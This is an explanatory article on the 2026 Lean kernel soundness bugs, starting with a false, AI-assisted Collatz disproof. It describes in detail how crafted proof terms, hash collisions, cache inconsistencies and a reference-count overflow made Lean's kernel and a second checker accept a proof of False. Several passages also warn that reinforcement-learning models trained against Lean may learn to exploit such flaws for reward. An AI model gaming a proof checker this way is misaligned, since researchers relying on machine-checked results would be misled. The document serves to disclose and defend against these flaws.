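# What the August 2026 Lean Collatz kernel bug means for trusting AI-generated formal proofs

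## Lean, its kernel and the false Collatz disproof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language against fixed rules of logic. In late July 2026 it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for nearly a century. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, had produced the disproof with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of an error in its kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. A second, independent program for checking Lean proofs also accepted it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the error. By then AI companies were citing Lean's acceptance of a proof as a reason to believe the mathematics their systems produce, so the error also mattered to people who don't use Lean.

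### The Collatz conjecture

Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Then do the same to the result, and keep going. Starting from 6, the sequence runs

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, remarks that it has attracted both serious mathematicians and cranks, and that extensive testing has never found a counterexample. Barina's computer search covers every starting number up to 2^71, or about 2.4 × 10^21, and Eric Merle (2026) relies on it for a partial result in *Conditional no-cycle proof for Collatz*. For the conjecture to be false, some larger number would have to enter a loop that doesn't include 1 or go on forever without repeating.

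Claims to have settled Collatz in Lean had appeared before Kumar's file exposed a fault in Lean itself. A year earlier, in July 2025, Alex Sweeney asked other Lean users about a supposed proof of only 140 lines (*Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, 2025). Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang replied that the proof's description looked like it was written by a language model and that a proof that short could not be right.

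### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users have since built mathlib, a shared library whose theorems any new proof can cite. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. In 2023, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that now develops Lean.

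A user begins with text. The tutorial *The Math Is Haunted*, on the site overreacted, opens with about the smallest theorem possible:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement, and the proof goes after the `:=`. Here the user has typed `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning but lets the user continue as if the theorem were proved. This is convenient partway through a long project, but leaving a `sorry` in at the end is dangerous because, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, Lean then also accepts everything that depends on the unproved lemma. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, gives a real proof, which uses the fact that anything equals itself.

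Lean's elaborator first fills in what the user left out. The user didn't specify what kind of number "2" is, so the elaborator treats it as a natural number. It then expands `rfl` into a complete formal object called the proof term, which here means "the rule of reflexivity, applied to the natural number 2". Next, the kernel computes which statement this term proves and checks it against the theorem's statement. If they match, Lean records the theorem as established.

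The comparison is mechanical because Lean is based on type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Whenever a proof applies this function, the kernel has to confirm that the argument has type A. A long proof contains a vast number of such applications. If the kernel leaves even one argument unchecked, it can accept a term of the wrong type, and the conclusion no longer follows.

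The elaborator has no such responsibility. Users can change much of it by inventing notation, automating routine steps, or writing metaprograms. Metaprograms run inside Lean, build terms themselves and can send them directly to the kernel. After the Collatz episode, some people proposed restricting them. De Moura (2026) rejected the idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. An attacker could bypass the elaborator anyway, by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by altering memory, so the kernel must reject bad terms wherever they come from. The argument is sound, but it makes the kernel solely responsible for catching them. The Lean FRO promises on its website that the "minimal trusted kernel guarantees absolute correctness". That is true only if the kernel has no soundness bug, meaning an error that lets it accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms.

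Axioms are the statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard ones, which Bartosz Naskrecki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, lists by their Lean names:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick a member from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal.

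Users can add their own axioms, even absurd ones, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them. A file can therefore contain no `sorry` and still assume what it claims to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so readers can check for unusual ones.

As a further protection, Lean can export the proof term, which records the entire proof, to a file that a separate program can check from the beginning without running any of the author's code. The main such program is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust; another is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. The reasoning is that two programs by different people are unlikely to contain the same mistake. In July users had to arrange a second check themselves. Since October they have been able to export a development and check it again with the single command `lake check`, as de Moura (2026)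 describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

### Why one proof of False proves everything

Logicians use "False" for a statement that cannot hold, such as a contradiction. An accepted proof of False is the worst thing that can happen to a proof assistant. To see why, suppose that someone has proved both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement.

1. P holds, so "P or Q" holds.
2. Not-P holds, which rules out the first half of "P or Q".
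3. Therefore Q holds.

Q could be the Collatz conjecture, its negation, or "2 = 3". In Lean the step is shorter still. `False` is a type with no members, and "not A" means a function that would turn any proof of A into a proof of `False`. Write `Collatz` for the formal statement of the conjecture, and suppose that `h` is a proof of `False`. Lean then accepts both of these:

```
theorem collatz_fails (h : False) : ¬ Collatz := fun _ => h
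theorem collatz_holds (h : False) : Collatz := h.elim
```

The first theorem takes a supposed proof of the conjecture, doesn't use it, and returns `h`. The second is a proof by cases. Proving something from a member of a type this way means covering each way that member could have been constructed. `False` has no constructors, so there are no cases to prove.

A disproof of Collatz obtained this way contains no information about the sequences. The same loophole could as easily have been used to "prove" the conjecture or settle some other famous problem. The loophole doesn't make older theorems false, and proofs that don't use it are as valid as before. But it does weaken the inference from "Lean accepted this" to "this is true", at least when the reader has no other reason to believe the proof.

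### Lean as a judge of AI-written proofs

AI developers need that inference because language models can write fluent proofs with a mistake buried in the middle, and an expert may take days to find it. Lean can check a proof without an expert. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* presents this as a way around a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: nobody can personally check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. On this account, Lean lets researchers use AI-generated proofs of lemmas without worrying about hallucinations.

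Developers also use Lean in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reliable judge is hard to build for most tasks, but one already exists for formal proofs, and a problem can be as simple as a Lean file with a `sorry` for the model to replace. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a co-author who signs as Max considers theorem proving the best domain in the world for this sort of training, and therefore expects models to learn to cheat at it. De Moura expressed a similar worry on a slide in the talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*: "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." If a model stumbles on a flaw in the kernel, exploiting it earns the same reward as proving a theorem.

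Companies have meanwhile made Lean part of how they announce results. OpenAI released ten mathematical results on August 1, 2026, each with a Lean proof. On September 4, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Four days later, OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next morning that this result also came in Lean. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code.

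The size of these proofs makes them harder for a reader to check. Hales's earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. The company asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), to look at them. His own machine ran out of memory while compiling the code, which compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

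People relied on Lean before AI wrote such proofs. According to a presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem about which he still had "small lingering doubts", and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean without fully understanding the argument. But that team wanted to know whether the theorem was true, so it had no reason to look for a gap in the kernel. An AI system may have such a reason if its training rewarded it for getting files accepted.

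### From the repository to the post-mortem

An AI-assisted disproof was plausible that July. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that several independent mathematicians confirmed the result.

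On July 25, six days later, Kumar published a repository with a Lean disproof of Collatz. It contained no `sorry`, and it named no starting number that fails to reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Kumar had earlier written *Candle* with Abrahamsson and Myreen, which describes a version of another proof assistant, HOL Light, that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max writes that Kumar's new company uses Candle and that the Collatz file was a cheeky part of its launch. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the file, Claude included, could tell it was a cheat.

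On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False that Lean accepted, and reported it to Lean's developers as issue #14576. The reduced proof no longer involved Collatz and was short enough to show where the kernel went wrong. Gopinathan had also found a memory error in Lean's runtime that spring, which kirancodes describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

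The Lean FRO's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), credited Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it. It warned that a malicious metaprogram could get the kernel to accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem". The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions use the type itself inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of trees. The note said the exploit also worked against Comparator, the Lean FRO's tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, and urged anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

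On July 30, Paulson, a veteran of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, published one of the first expert commentaries. He said he had no wish to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he took the case as evidence that Lean's designers had put too much into the kernel.

De Moura published the post-mortem on August 1, the same day as OpenAI's ten results. He described the fault as a programming mistake in the kernel and stressed that the theory behind Lean was intact. Ordinary Lean text could not trigger the bug because the elaborator catches the bad term. Only a metaprogram that passed the term directly to the kernel could exploit it, so a mathematician writing proofs in the usual way would not have hit it by accident.

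The disproof, the report and the fix all date from July. People call it an August bug because the wider discussion followed the post-mortem, and because the public entry in the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), is dated August 20. According to that entry, the exploit proves False with no `sorry` and no axioms, so `#print axioms`, one of the usual checks, would not have revealed the problem.

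A wrong proof got past the kernel, the axiom list, Comparator and one version of an independent checker, but people who looked at it recognised it as a cheat within days. It was a small file with an extraordinary claim, the easiest kind to suspect. Which of Lean's safeguards failed in July, which held, and what can they guarantee for a proof of several million lines that an AI system wrote and no person has read?

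## How a wrong proof passed two checkers

A Lean proof can define new data types, and the kernel has to approve each definition before the proof can use it. Lean's kernel accepted the Collatz file because it failed to check one argument in one kind of data type. nanoda, the other checker, did check that argument, but the version that accepted the file had a separate bug that made it check the argument incorrectly.

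### A tree that holds a list of trees

An inductive type is a data type that a user defines by giving the ways to build its members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. A tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Here `node` is the only constructor, meaning the only way to build a tree. It makes a leaf from an empty list and a bigger tree from a list of leaves. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because it appears inside `List` in its own definition.

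Some definitions that refer to themselves lead to contradictions, so the kernel has to rule those out. It also has to generate the rule for proofs by induction, which lets a user prove something about all trees by showing that it holds for a node whenever it holds for the trees inside. The kernel has a procedure for types that refer to each other directly. It reduces the nested case to that one by making a private copy of `List` that holds only trees:

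```
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | nil  : TreeList
  | cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

The kernel checks these two types together, generates the induction rule and then changes the auxiliary type `TreeList` back to `List Tree`, so users never see the copy. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, worked this out from comments in the kernel's source code. He had thought the elaborator did the rewriting. If it had, the kernel would have checked the rewritten types like any others, and a mistake in the rewriting could not have led to a proof of False.

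During the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, Lean's developers added nested types to the kernel and made projections, which read a field out of a structure, a basic operation. The Collatz file used both features. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says such extensions were made for performance and that some soundness bugs entered the kernel in the process, whereas nobody had ever reported one in the Lean 3 kernel.

### The argument that disappeared

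Types can take parameters, such as the type of the items in a `List`. Programmers call a parameter "phantom" if none of the type's fields use it. Phantom parameters are useful as labels. For example, a program can label one length as metres and another as feet, so that Lean reports an error if the program tries to add them, even though both are stored as plain numbers.

Suppose that each node holds a list with a numerical label:

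```
structure LabelledList (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  items : List α

inductive Tree where
  | node : LabelledList Tree 7 → Tree
```

The `α` stands for the type of the items. The label has to be a natural number, but the only field, `items`, doesn't mention it. When the kernel rewrites this definition, it makes a copy of `LabelledList` as well as a copy of `List`:

```
mutual
inductive Tree where
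  | node : TreeLabelled → Tree
inductive TreeLabelled where
  | mk : TreeList → TreeLabelled
inductive TreeList where
  | nil  : TreeList
  | cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

The copy no longer contains the 7. Before the fix, the kernel type-checked the copies but not the arguments that were dropped in making them. Someone could have replaced the 7 with a true-or-false value, and the kernel would have accepted it. When the kernel then restored the original types, the wrong argument returned as part of a definition that the kernel treated as checked.

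The kernel still checked parameters that a field mentions. If `items` had to contain exactly `label` items, the 7 would have appeared in the copy, where the kernel would have checked it. The elaborator checks even phantom arguments. Thomas, Max's co-author on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, reports that writing the bad definition from the Collatz file as normal source text produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

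### From a wrong argument to a proof of False

A wrong label can cause problems even though no field uses it. `LabelledList Tree 7` and `LabelledList Tree 8` are different types, and the kernel has to compare their labels to tell them apart. It assumes that both labels are well-typed. If one isn't, the comparison can give a nonsensical result.

One badly typed term can be enough to make the kernel accept a proof of False. Suppose a function `P` turns `true` into the statement 2 = 2 and `false` into the statement False. `P true` is trivial to prove. The kernel accepts a proof of one statement as a proof of another when both compute to the same thing, which `P true` and `P false` do not. But if a badly typed term gets the kernel to treat `true` and `false` as equal, the kernel will also accept the proof of 2 = 2 as a proof of False.

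The Collatz file exploited the bug less directly. Lean's developers have preserved its core as *Test "nested-unused-param"*, where the unchecked argument is a malformed projection. A structure is a type with one constructor and a fixed set of fields, such as a point with two coordinates. Inside the kernel, a projection consists of a structure's name, the number of a field and the value to read it from. The exploit defines two unrelated structures, `C` and `W`, and tries to read the first field of `C` from a value of `W`, which is like reading the first coordinate of something that isn't a point. Under Lean's rules that expression has no type, so the kernel should reject any definition that contains it.

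The exploit also interferes with the kernel's cache, where the kernel stores results to save time. The kernel looks up these results using a hash, a short number it computes from an expression. Different expressions usually have different hashes, but the exploit pads two expressions until their hashes match, so the kernel treats one as the other. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) identifies the two as padded Boolean constants and describes the result as a mismatch between the type the kernel assigns to a term and what the term actually is. Brossard, who works in computer security, also built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 with checking at its strictest setting.

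### The gap in nanoda

When nanoda reached the same definition, it did type-check the phantom argument, but the version that accepted the Collatz file didn't verify the type name in a projection. It therefore let a projection for `C` read from a value of `W`. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, which is unrelated to Lean's, and according to de Moura the fix came a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. That puts the fix at around July 21, a few days before Kumar published the repository. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file.

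On de Moura's account, the two programs compare as follows:

| Checker | Type-checks the phantom argument? | Checks the name in a projection? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | No | Yes |
| nanoda before its fix | Yes | No |
| Both after their fixes | Yes | Yes |

Lean's kernel would have rejected the malformed projection but never checked it, and nanoda checked it without detecting the error.

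Lean's bug left room for almost any ill-typed term, so an attacker could choose one that also exploited a weakness in the other checker. This makes it less remarkable that both failed on the same proof. The Lean FRO wrote in its release note that, by the nature of the bug, a proof can exploit it and an unrelated bug in an external checker at the same time. Nanoda therefore did not need to repeat Lean's mistake for both to fail, which matters for how much protection a second checker gives. Lean4lean did repeat the mistake, because Carneiro had carried over the treatment of inductive types from Lean's kernel, which lacked the necessary check.

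It remains unclear how the AI-assisted file came to use a nanoda bug that Chen had reported only days earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but, according to de Moura, cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available, so several people were likely to find it at about the same time. If the model had not read the report, it helped find both weaknesses, which would be more impressive and more worrying than combining a known one with a new one.

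### Where the CVE record differs

On August 2, Brossard wrote to a security mailing list to request a CVE entry for the Lean bug. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, reserved one on August 10 and published the entry ten days later, according to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

The description, which also appears in the US government's database as NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, lists two faults. The first, which gives the record its title, is that Lean's kernel does not check that the structure named in a projection matches the value. The second is the missing check on the arguments of nested types, which the post-mortem also describes. De Moura places the projection fault in nanoda, a program the description does not mention.

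VulnCheck's own record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, supports de Moura because it lists Lean 4.32.2 as the first safe release in its series. That release fixed the bug by type-checking the previously unchecked arguments. If Lean's type checker had been unable to recognise a projection with the wrong name, the fix would not have worked, because the kernel would have checked the malformed projection and accepted it.

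The mistake probably comes from the wording of the request. Brossard had written that the kernel failed to validate projections "in nested inductive type declarations", which is true of phantom arguments, because the kernel did not validate those at all. Without the quoted words, the sentence becomes a claim about projections everywhere. Lean did have a related weakness, though. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a change, PR 14631, that makes the kernel check the names when it compares two projections. If the kernel had been ignoring the names in such comparisons, that may be why matching hashes were useful to the exploit. The developers class the change as hardening, not as a fix for a known soundness bug.

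The record improves on the request in other ways. Brossard included the hash collision under the root cause, while the record classifies it as a technique for reaching the flaw. Brossard also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean 4.32.2, which did, was dated five days earlier. The record correctly lists the affected versions as everything before 4.32.2 and the test release 4.33.0-rc1. It names Gopinathan as the finder and puts Kumar under "other", although the Lean FRO credits Kumar with the discovery. Brossard proposed a severity of 7.1 out of 10 ("high"), and VulnCheck settled on 6.8 ("medium"), using a newer version of the scoring system.

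The disagreement about projections matters in practice because developers of other Lean checkers who relied on the record's title would test how their programs handle projections and might never test phantom parameters.

### The repair and the case it missed

The fix, PR 14577, makes the kernel type-check the arguments of a nested type even if they drop out of the auxiliary copy, so the kernel now rejects the Collatz file. During review, Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related definition that the fix would still accept.

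Adjedj's example breaks a rule about parameters. If a type `E` takes a parameter `w`, every occurrence of `E` in its own definition should be `E w`. The kernel already enforced this for ordinary occurrences but not for ones inside another type. In the example, the constructor for `E w` takes a value of type `L (E ⟨false⟩)`, where the fixed value `⟨false⟩` replaces `w`. Type-checking doesn't catch this because `⟨false⟩` has the same type as `w`.

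Nobody has derived a proof of False from this. According to Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, `L` stores nothing in the example, so every `E w` has exactly one member. If `L` did store a member of `E ⟨false⟩`, another kernel check would already reject the definition. The developers fixed this anyway with PR 14582, released in Lean 4.33.1 on August 21. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the kernel now rejects any definition in which the new type occurs with anything other than its own parameters. The elaborator already enforced this rule, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the change as affecting only definitions sent directly to the kernel.

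Both cases are now in the Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same test files. In Lean's test based on the Collatz exploit, 15 of the 19 entries reject the file, including the current versions of Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The old Lean 4.28.0 kernel still accepts it. Nanoda and lean4lean accept Adjedj's case, but Lean's nightly build rejects it. The arena counts either answer as acceptable because nobody has settled which one is right.

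### An implementation bug or a flaw in the theory

De Moura's assurance that Lean's theory was intact depends on the difference between a flaw in the theory and an implementation bug. If the theory were flawed, Lean's rules would allow a proof of False. Every correct checker would accept that proof, and mathematicians would have to change the rules and find out which theorems could still be proved. An implementation bug means that the program did not follow the rules. Developers can fix the program, and users can recheck their old proofs with the new version, as Brossard advised organisations with security-critical proofs to do.

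Lean's rules require every argument to have the expected type, but the kernel didn't check one argument in the Collatz file, so the fault was in the kernel rather than the theory. *Lean4Lean* recounts Carneiro's proof that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. If that stronger set theory is free of contradictions, so is the theory that Carneiro analysed.

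But the kernel doesn't implement exactly that theory. When Breitner looked for nested types in Carneiro's *The Type Theory of Lean*, he found that it didn't even support mutually defined ones. Thomas, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, wishes for a type theory that someone could write down in full, instead of one defined as "whatever the kernel accepts". A checker's answer is an implementation bug only if it breaks a rule, and in Adjedj's example there was no agreed rule. De Moura is right about the exploit that prompted the post-mortem, but his distinction will be harder to apply to Lean's more unusual inductive types until someone specifies them completely.

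### The proposal to restrict metaprogramming

Some people proposed restricting metaprograms after the episode, which has some merit on security grounds. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, explains in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* that a Lean file can redefine what the word `theorem` does, replace the parser that reads the rest of the file, or run code that alters the user's copy of Lean as soon as another file imports it.

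De Moura rejected the idea because soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component such as the elaborator. He sees the separation of elaborator and kernel as one of the main advantages of proof terms, because the kernel can check a finished term however it was produced. If Lean relied on the elaborator to keep some definitions out, users would also have to trust the elaborator, which is much larger than the kernel and which users can modify.

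A comparison with another bug from the same month supports him. On July 22 the developers fixed a fault that a metaprogram could exploit only from within the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that checking a proof with Comparator was safe from it, so keeping untrusted code away from the kernel was an adequate defence. That defence did not work against the Collatz exploit. The test file in the Kernel Arena contains only exported definitions and proofs, with no metaprogram to run, and the old kernel still accepts it. A ban on metaprograms would have made such a file less convenient to produce, but anyone could still have written it with another tool.

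Restrictions would also remove a way to detect bad definitions. Thomas suggests a metaprogram that writes every definition in a suspicious proof back out as ordinary source text and checks which ones Lean rejects. The bad definition in the Collatz file fails that test. An investigator can run the test safely by loading the exported definitions into a fresh copy of Lean, without executing any of the author's code.

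## Other kernel bugs found with AI in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of seven soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the kernel between July 22 and August 21, 2026. AI helped find all seven. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such bugs over many years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and a short spike in discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

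### The search before July

People were using AI to look for kernel bugs months before Kumar published the Collatz file. In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in the Lean kernel, several unofficial Lean checkers and the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

The memory error Gopinathan found that spring was outside the kernel, in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for Lean programs. kirancodes describes finding it by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. The program was a version of the compression library zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean, but the proof did not cover the runtime.

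### Hulin's bug

Patrick Hulin found the first of the seven kernel bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed the bug on July 22, three days before the Collatz file appeared.

The bug concerns temporary variables. To check a proof of "if A then B", the kernel introduces a variable that stands for a proof of A, checks the rest, and then discards the variable. A finished declaration must not contain any of these leftovers. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later computation. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* sets out how a metaprogram could use the gap:

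1. It gets the kernel to create a temporary variable that stands for a proof of False. This is legitimate, since an argument may assume anything. The kernel stores the variable's type in its cache.
2. It ends the assumption but keeps the same type checker running, so the cache entry remains.
3. It submits an opaque declaration whose entire content is the old variable. The kernel looks in the cache before it tests whether the variable still exists, finds the type False, and accepts the declaration.

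The result contains no `sorry` and depends on no axioms. But the attack works only inside the kernel's process because it needs the old cache entry. A checker that reads the exported proof starts with an empty cache, so it has no entry that makes the variable count as a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) adds that a malicious metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new abilities.

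VulnCheck lists 4.32.2 as the first safe version, but 4.32.1 was released to fix this bug. VulnCheck also gives the bug the same severity score as the Collatz bug, although only the Collatz bug could affect people who check exported proofs in a fresh process.

### OpenAI's first batch

By August 1, four days after Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, Lean's developers had fixed more kernel bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six pull requests (proposed changes to Lean's code) and says that reaching any of the bugs required a metaprogram and that nanoda caught them all.

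The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six pull requests as fixes for soundness bugs and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. Another has no known effect on soundness because it concerns only declarations marked `partial` or `unsafe`, and the last is not a soundness fix.

One of the three soundness bugs involved the private copies that the kernel makes of nested types. The kernel gives these copies names containing `_nested`, and users could choose names that clashed with them. The second bug was in Lean's module system. The third was that the kernel sometimes failed to detect that a type might turn out to be a proposition. This was the only bug in the batch that also affected Comparator.

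That last mistake is dangerous because Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. The rule is convenient because mathematicians rarely care which proof of a lemma a later theorem uses, but it is safe only if nobody can read data out of a proof. Suppose one proof contained `true`, another proof of the same proposition contained `false`, and Lean let a user read those values. The proofs would be equal, so `true` would equal `false`, and a proof of False would follow. The kernel therefore has to give the same answer every time it checks whether something is a proposition. Selsam's next two kernel bugs both made it possible to get different answers.

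### A cache of equalities

The kernel constantly checks whether two terms compute to the same thing. Its answer is reliable when it finds that they do, but its method misses some equalities. It can therefore find that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to find that A equals C.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a file in the Kernel Arena, contains three such terms, A, B and C. Each is a function that includes a proof. The kernel matches A with B, and B with C after computing a few steps, because it can treat the proofs in each pair as interchangeable. But the proofs in A and C prove different statements, one about the number 1 and the other about 0, so the kernel cannot interchange them and reports no match.

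To save time, the kernel used to put terms that it had found equal into groups. Once it had matched A with B and B with C, all three were in one group. It then looked up later comparisons roughly as follows:

```
if a and b are the same object:    equal
if hash(a) ≠ hash(b):              no stored answer
if a and b are in the same group:  equal
```

A comparison of A with C could now succeed, although it failed when the kernel made it first. The result could also depend on the hashes, because the kernel consulted the groups only when the hashes matched. An answer of "equal" was correct in itself, since things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The danger was that the kernel could make the same comparison twice and get different answers.

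The exploit makes this happen while the kernel generates the induction rule for a new type. One constructor takes an argument that counts as a smaller member of the type only if the kernel finds A equal to C. The kernel examines the constructor in two passes. The first works out what a proof by induction has to supply, and the second writes the rule for computing with such a proof. The hashes match in the first pass, so the kernel counts the argument as a smaller member and requires a function of four arguments, including an induction hypothesis. They don't match in the second, so the rule passes only three arguments, and the next argument fills the place meant for the hypothesis. The exploit uses this error to make a proposition compute to the type whose two distinct members are true and false. Proof irrelevance makes all proofs of a proposition equal, so true equals false, which is a contradiction.

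Making hashes match in one pass but not the other takes precise work. The kernel numbers its temporary variables as it creates them, and whoever built the test chose constants and padding so that the hashes collide for variables 3 and 9 but not for variable 14. If one of the collisions failed, the affected kernels rejected the file with an error.

The official kernel accepted the file in Lean 4.28.0, 4.29.1, 4.33.0 and the nightly build of August 1. PR 14806 replaced the groups with a cache that stores a result only for the exact pair of terms compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect later ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records the release of the fix on August 21. According to the same page, Selsam reported the fault and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from it.

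In the same release, PR 14808 added a more general safeguard. The kernel previously installed the induction rules it generated without checking them. It now checks that each computation rule produces a result of the expected type, which would expose a missing induction hypothesis whatever the cause.

Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* uses the faulty cache differently, with the comparison determining whether a type is a proposition. The kernel treats the type as a proposition in one place, so proof irrelevance applies, but not in another, so the exploit can read a true-or-false value out of a proof.

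### A proposition that changes status

Selsam's other kernel bug leads to the same contradiction without involving the cache. Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* defines a family of types called `Owner`, with one type for each proof `h` of a statement P. Whether `Owner h` is a proposition depends on a calculation that involves `h`. While `h` is an unspecified variable, the calculation finishes with the answer "proposition", so the kernel accepts the whole family as propositions.

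The exploit then replaces `h` with a specific proof called `witness`. This is a proof of a different statement, Q, but the kernel treats P and Q as equal and so allows the substitution. For `witness` the calculation gets stuck partway. The kernel's test for propositions should have reported an error at that point. Instead it answered that `Owner witness` was not a proposition, because the result was not literally the one for propositions. From there the proof of False is short:

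1. Make two members of `Owner witness`, one containing `true` and the other `false`.
2. The kernel accepted `Owner` as a family of propositions, so by proof irrelevance the two members are equal.
3. The kernel's test says that `Owner witness` is not a proposition, so it lets the exploit read the values.
4. Equal members must give equal values, so `true` equals `false`.

The proof uses no axioms. Every comparison in it gives the same result in a fresh session, so repairing the cache would not have blocked the proof. PR 14807, also in Lean 4.33.1, makes the kernel raise an error when the calculation gets stuck. The developers then found that another file in the kernel contained its own copy of the faulty test, next to a comment that the code should use the shared one. PR 14843 corrected the copy.

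Blocking the third step alone would not have been enough either. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, an exploit that Selsam generated with OpenAI's internal models, stores a type inside the proof and recovers it through the induction rule, without ever reading a value directly. The kernel then accepts a member of `Empty`, a type that has no members. The exploit uses only one axiom, `propext`, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

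Like the Collatz bug, these two are implementation mistakes, but they are harder to spot than a missing check. The kernel's comparison method was known to miss some equalities, which is harmless if it only makes Lean reject a valid proof. This became a soundness problem because other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer each time.

### Bugs beneath the kernel

Even a correct kernel can accept an invalid proof if the software it runs on has a bug. Selsam's third route to False in August exploited a bug in Lean's runtime. Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion references. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make the counter overflow. The official kernel would then keep using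 memory that Lean had already freed, and the attacker could use this to prove False. PR 14838 freezes the count when it overflows. The bug did not affect checkers that don't use Lean's runtime.

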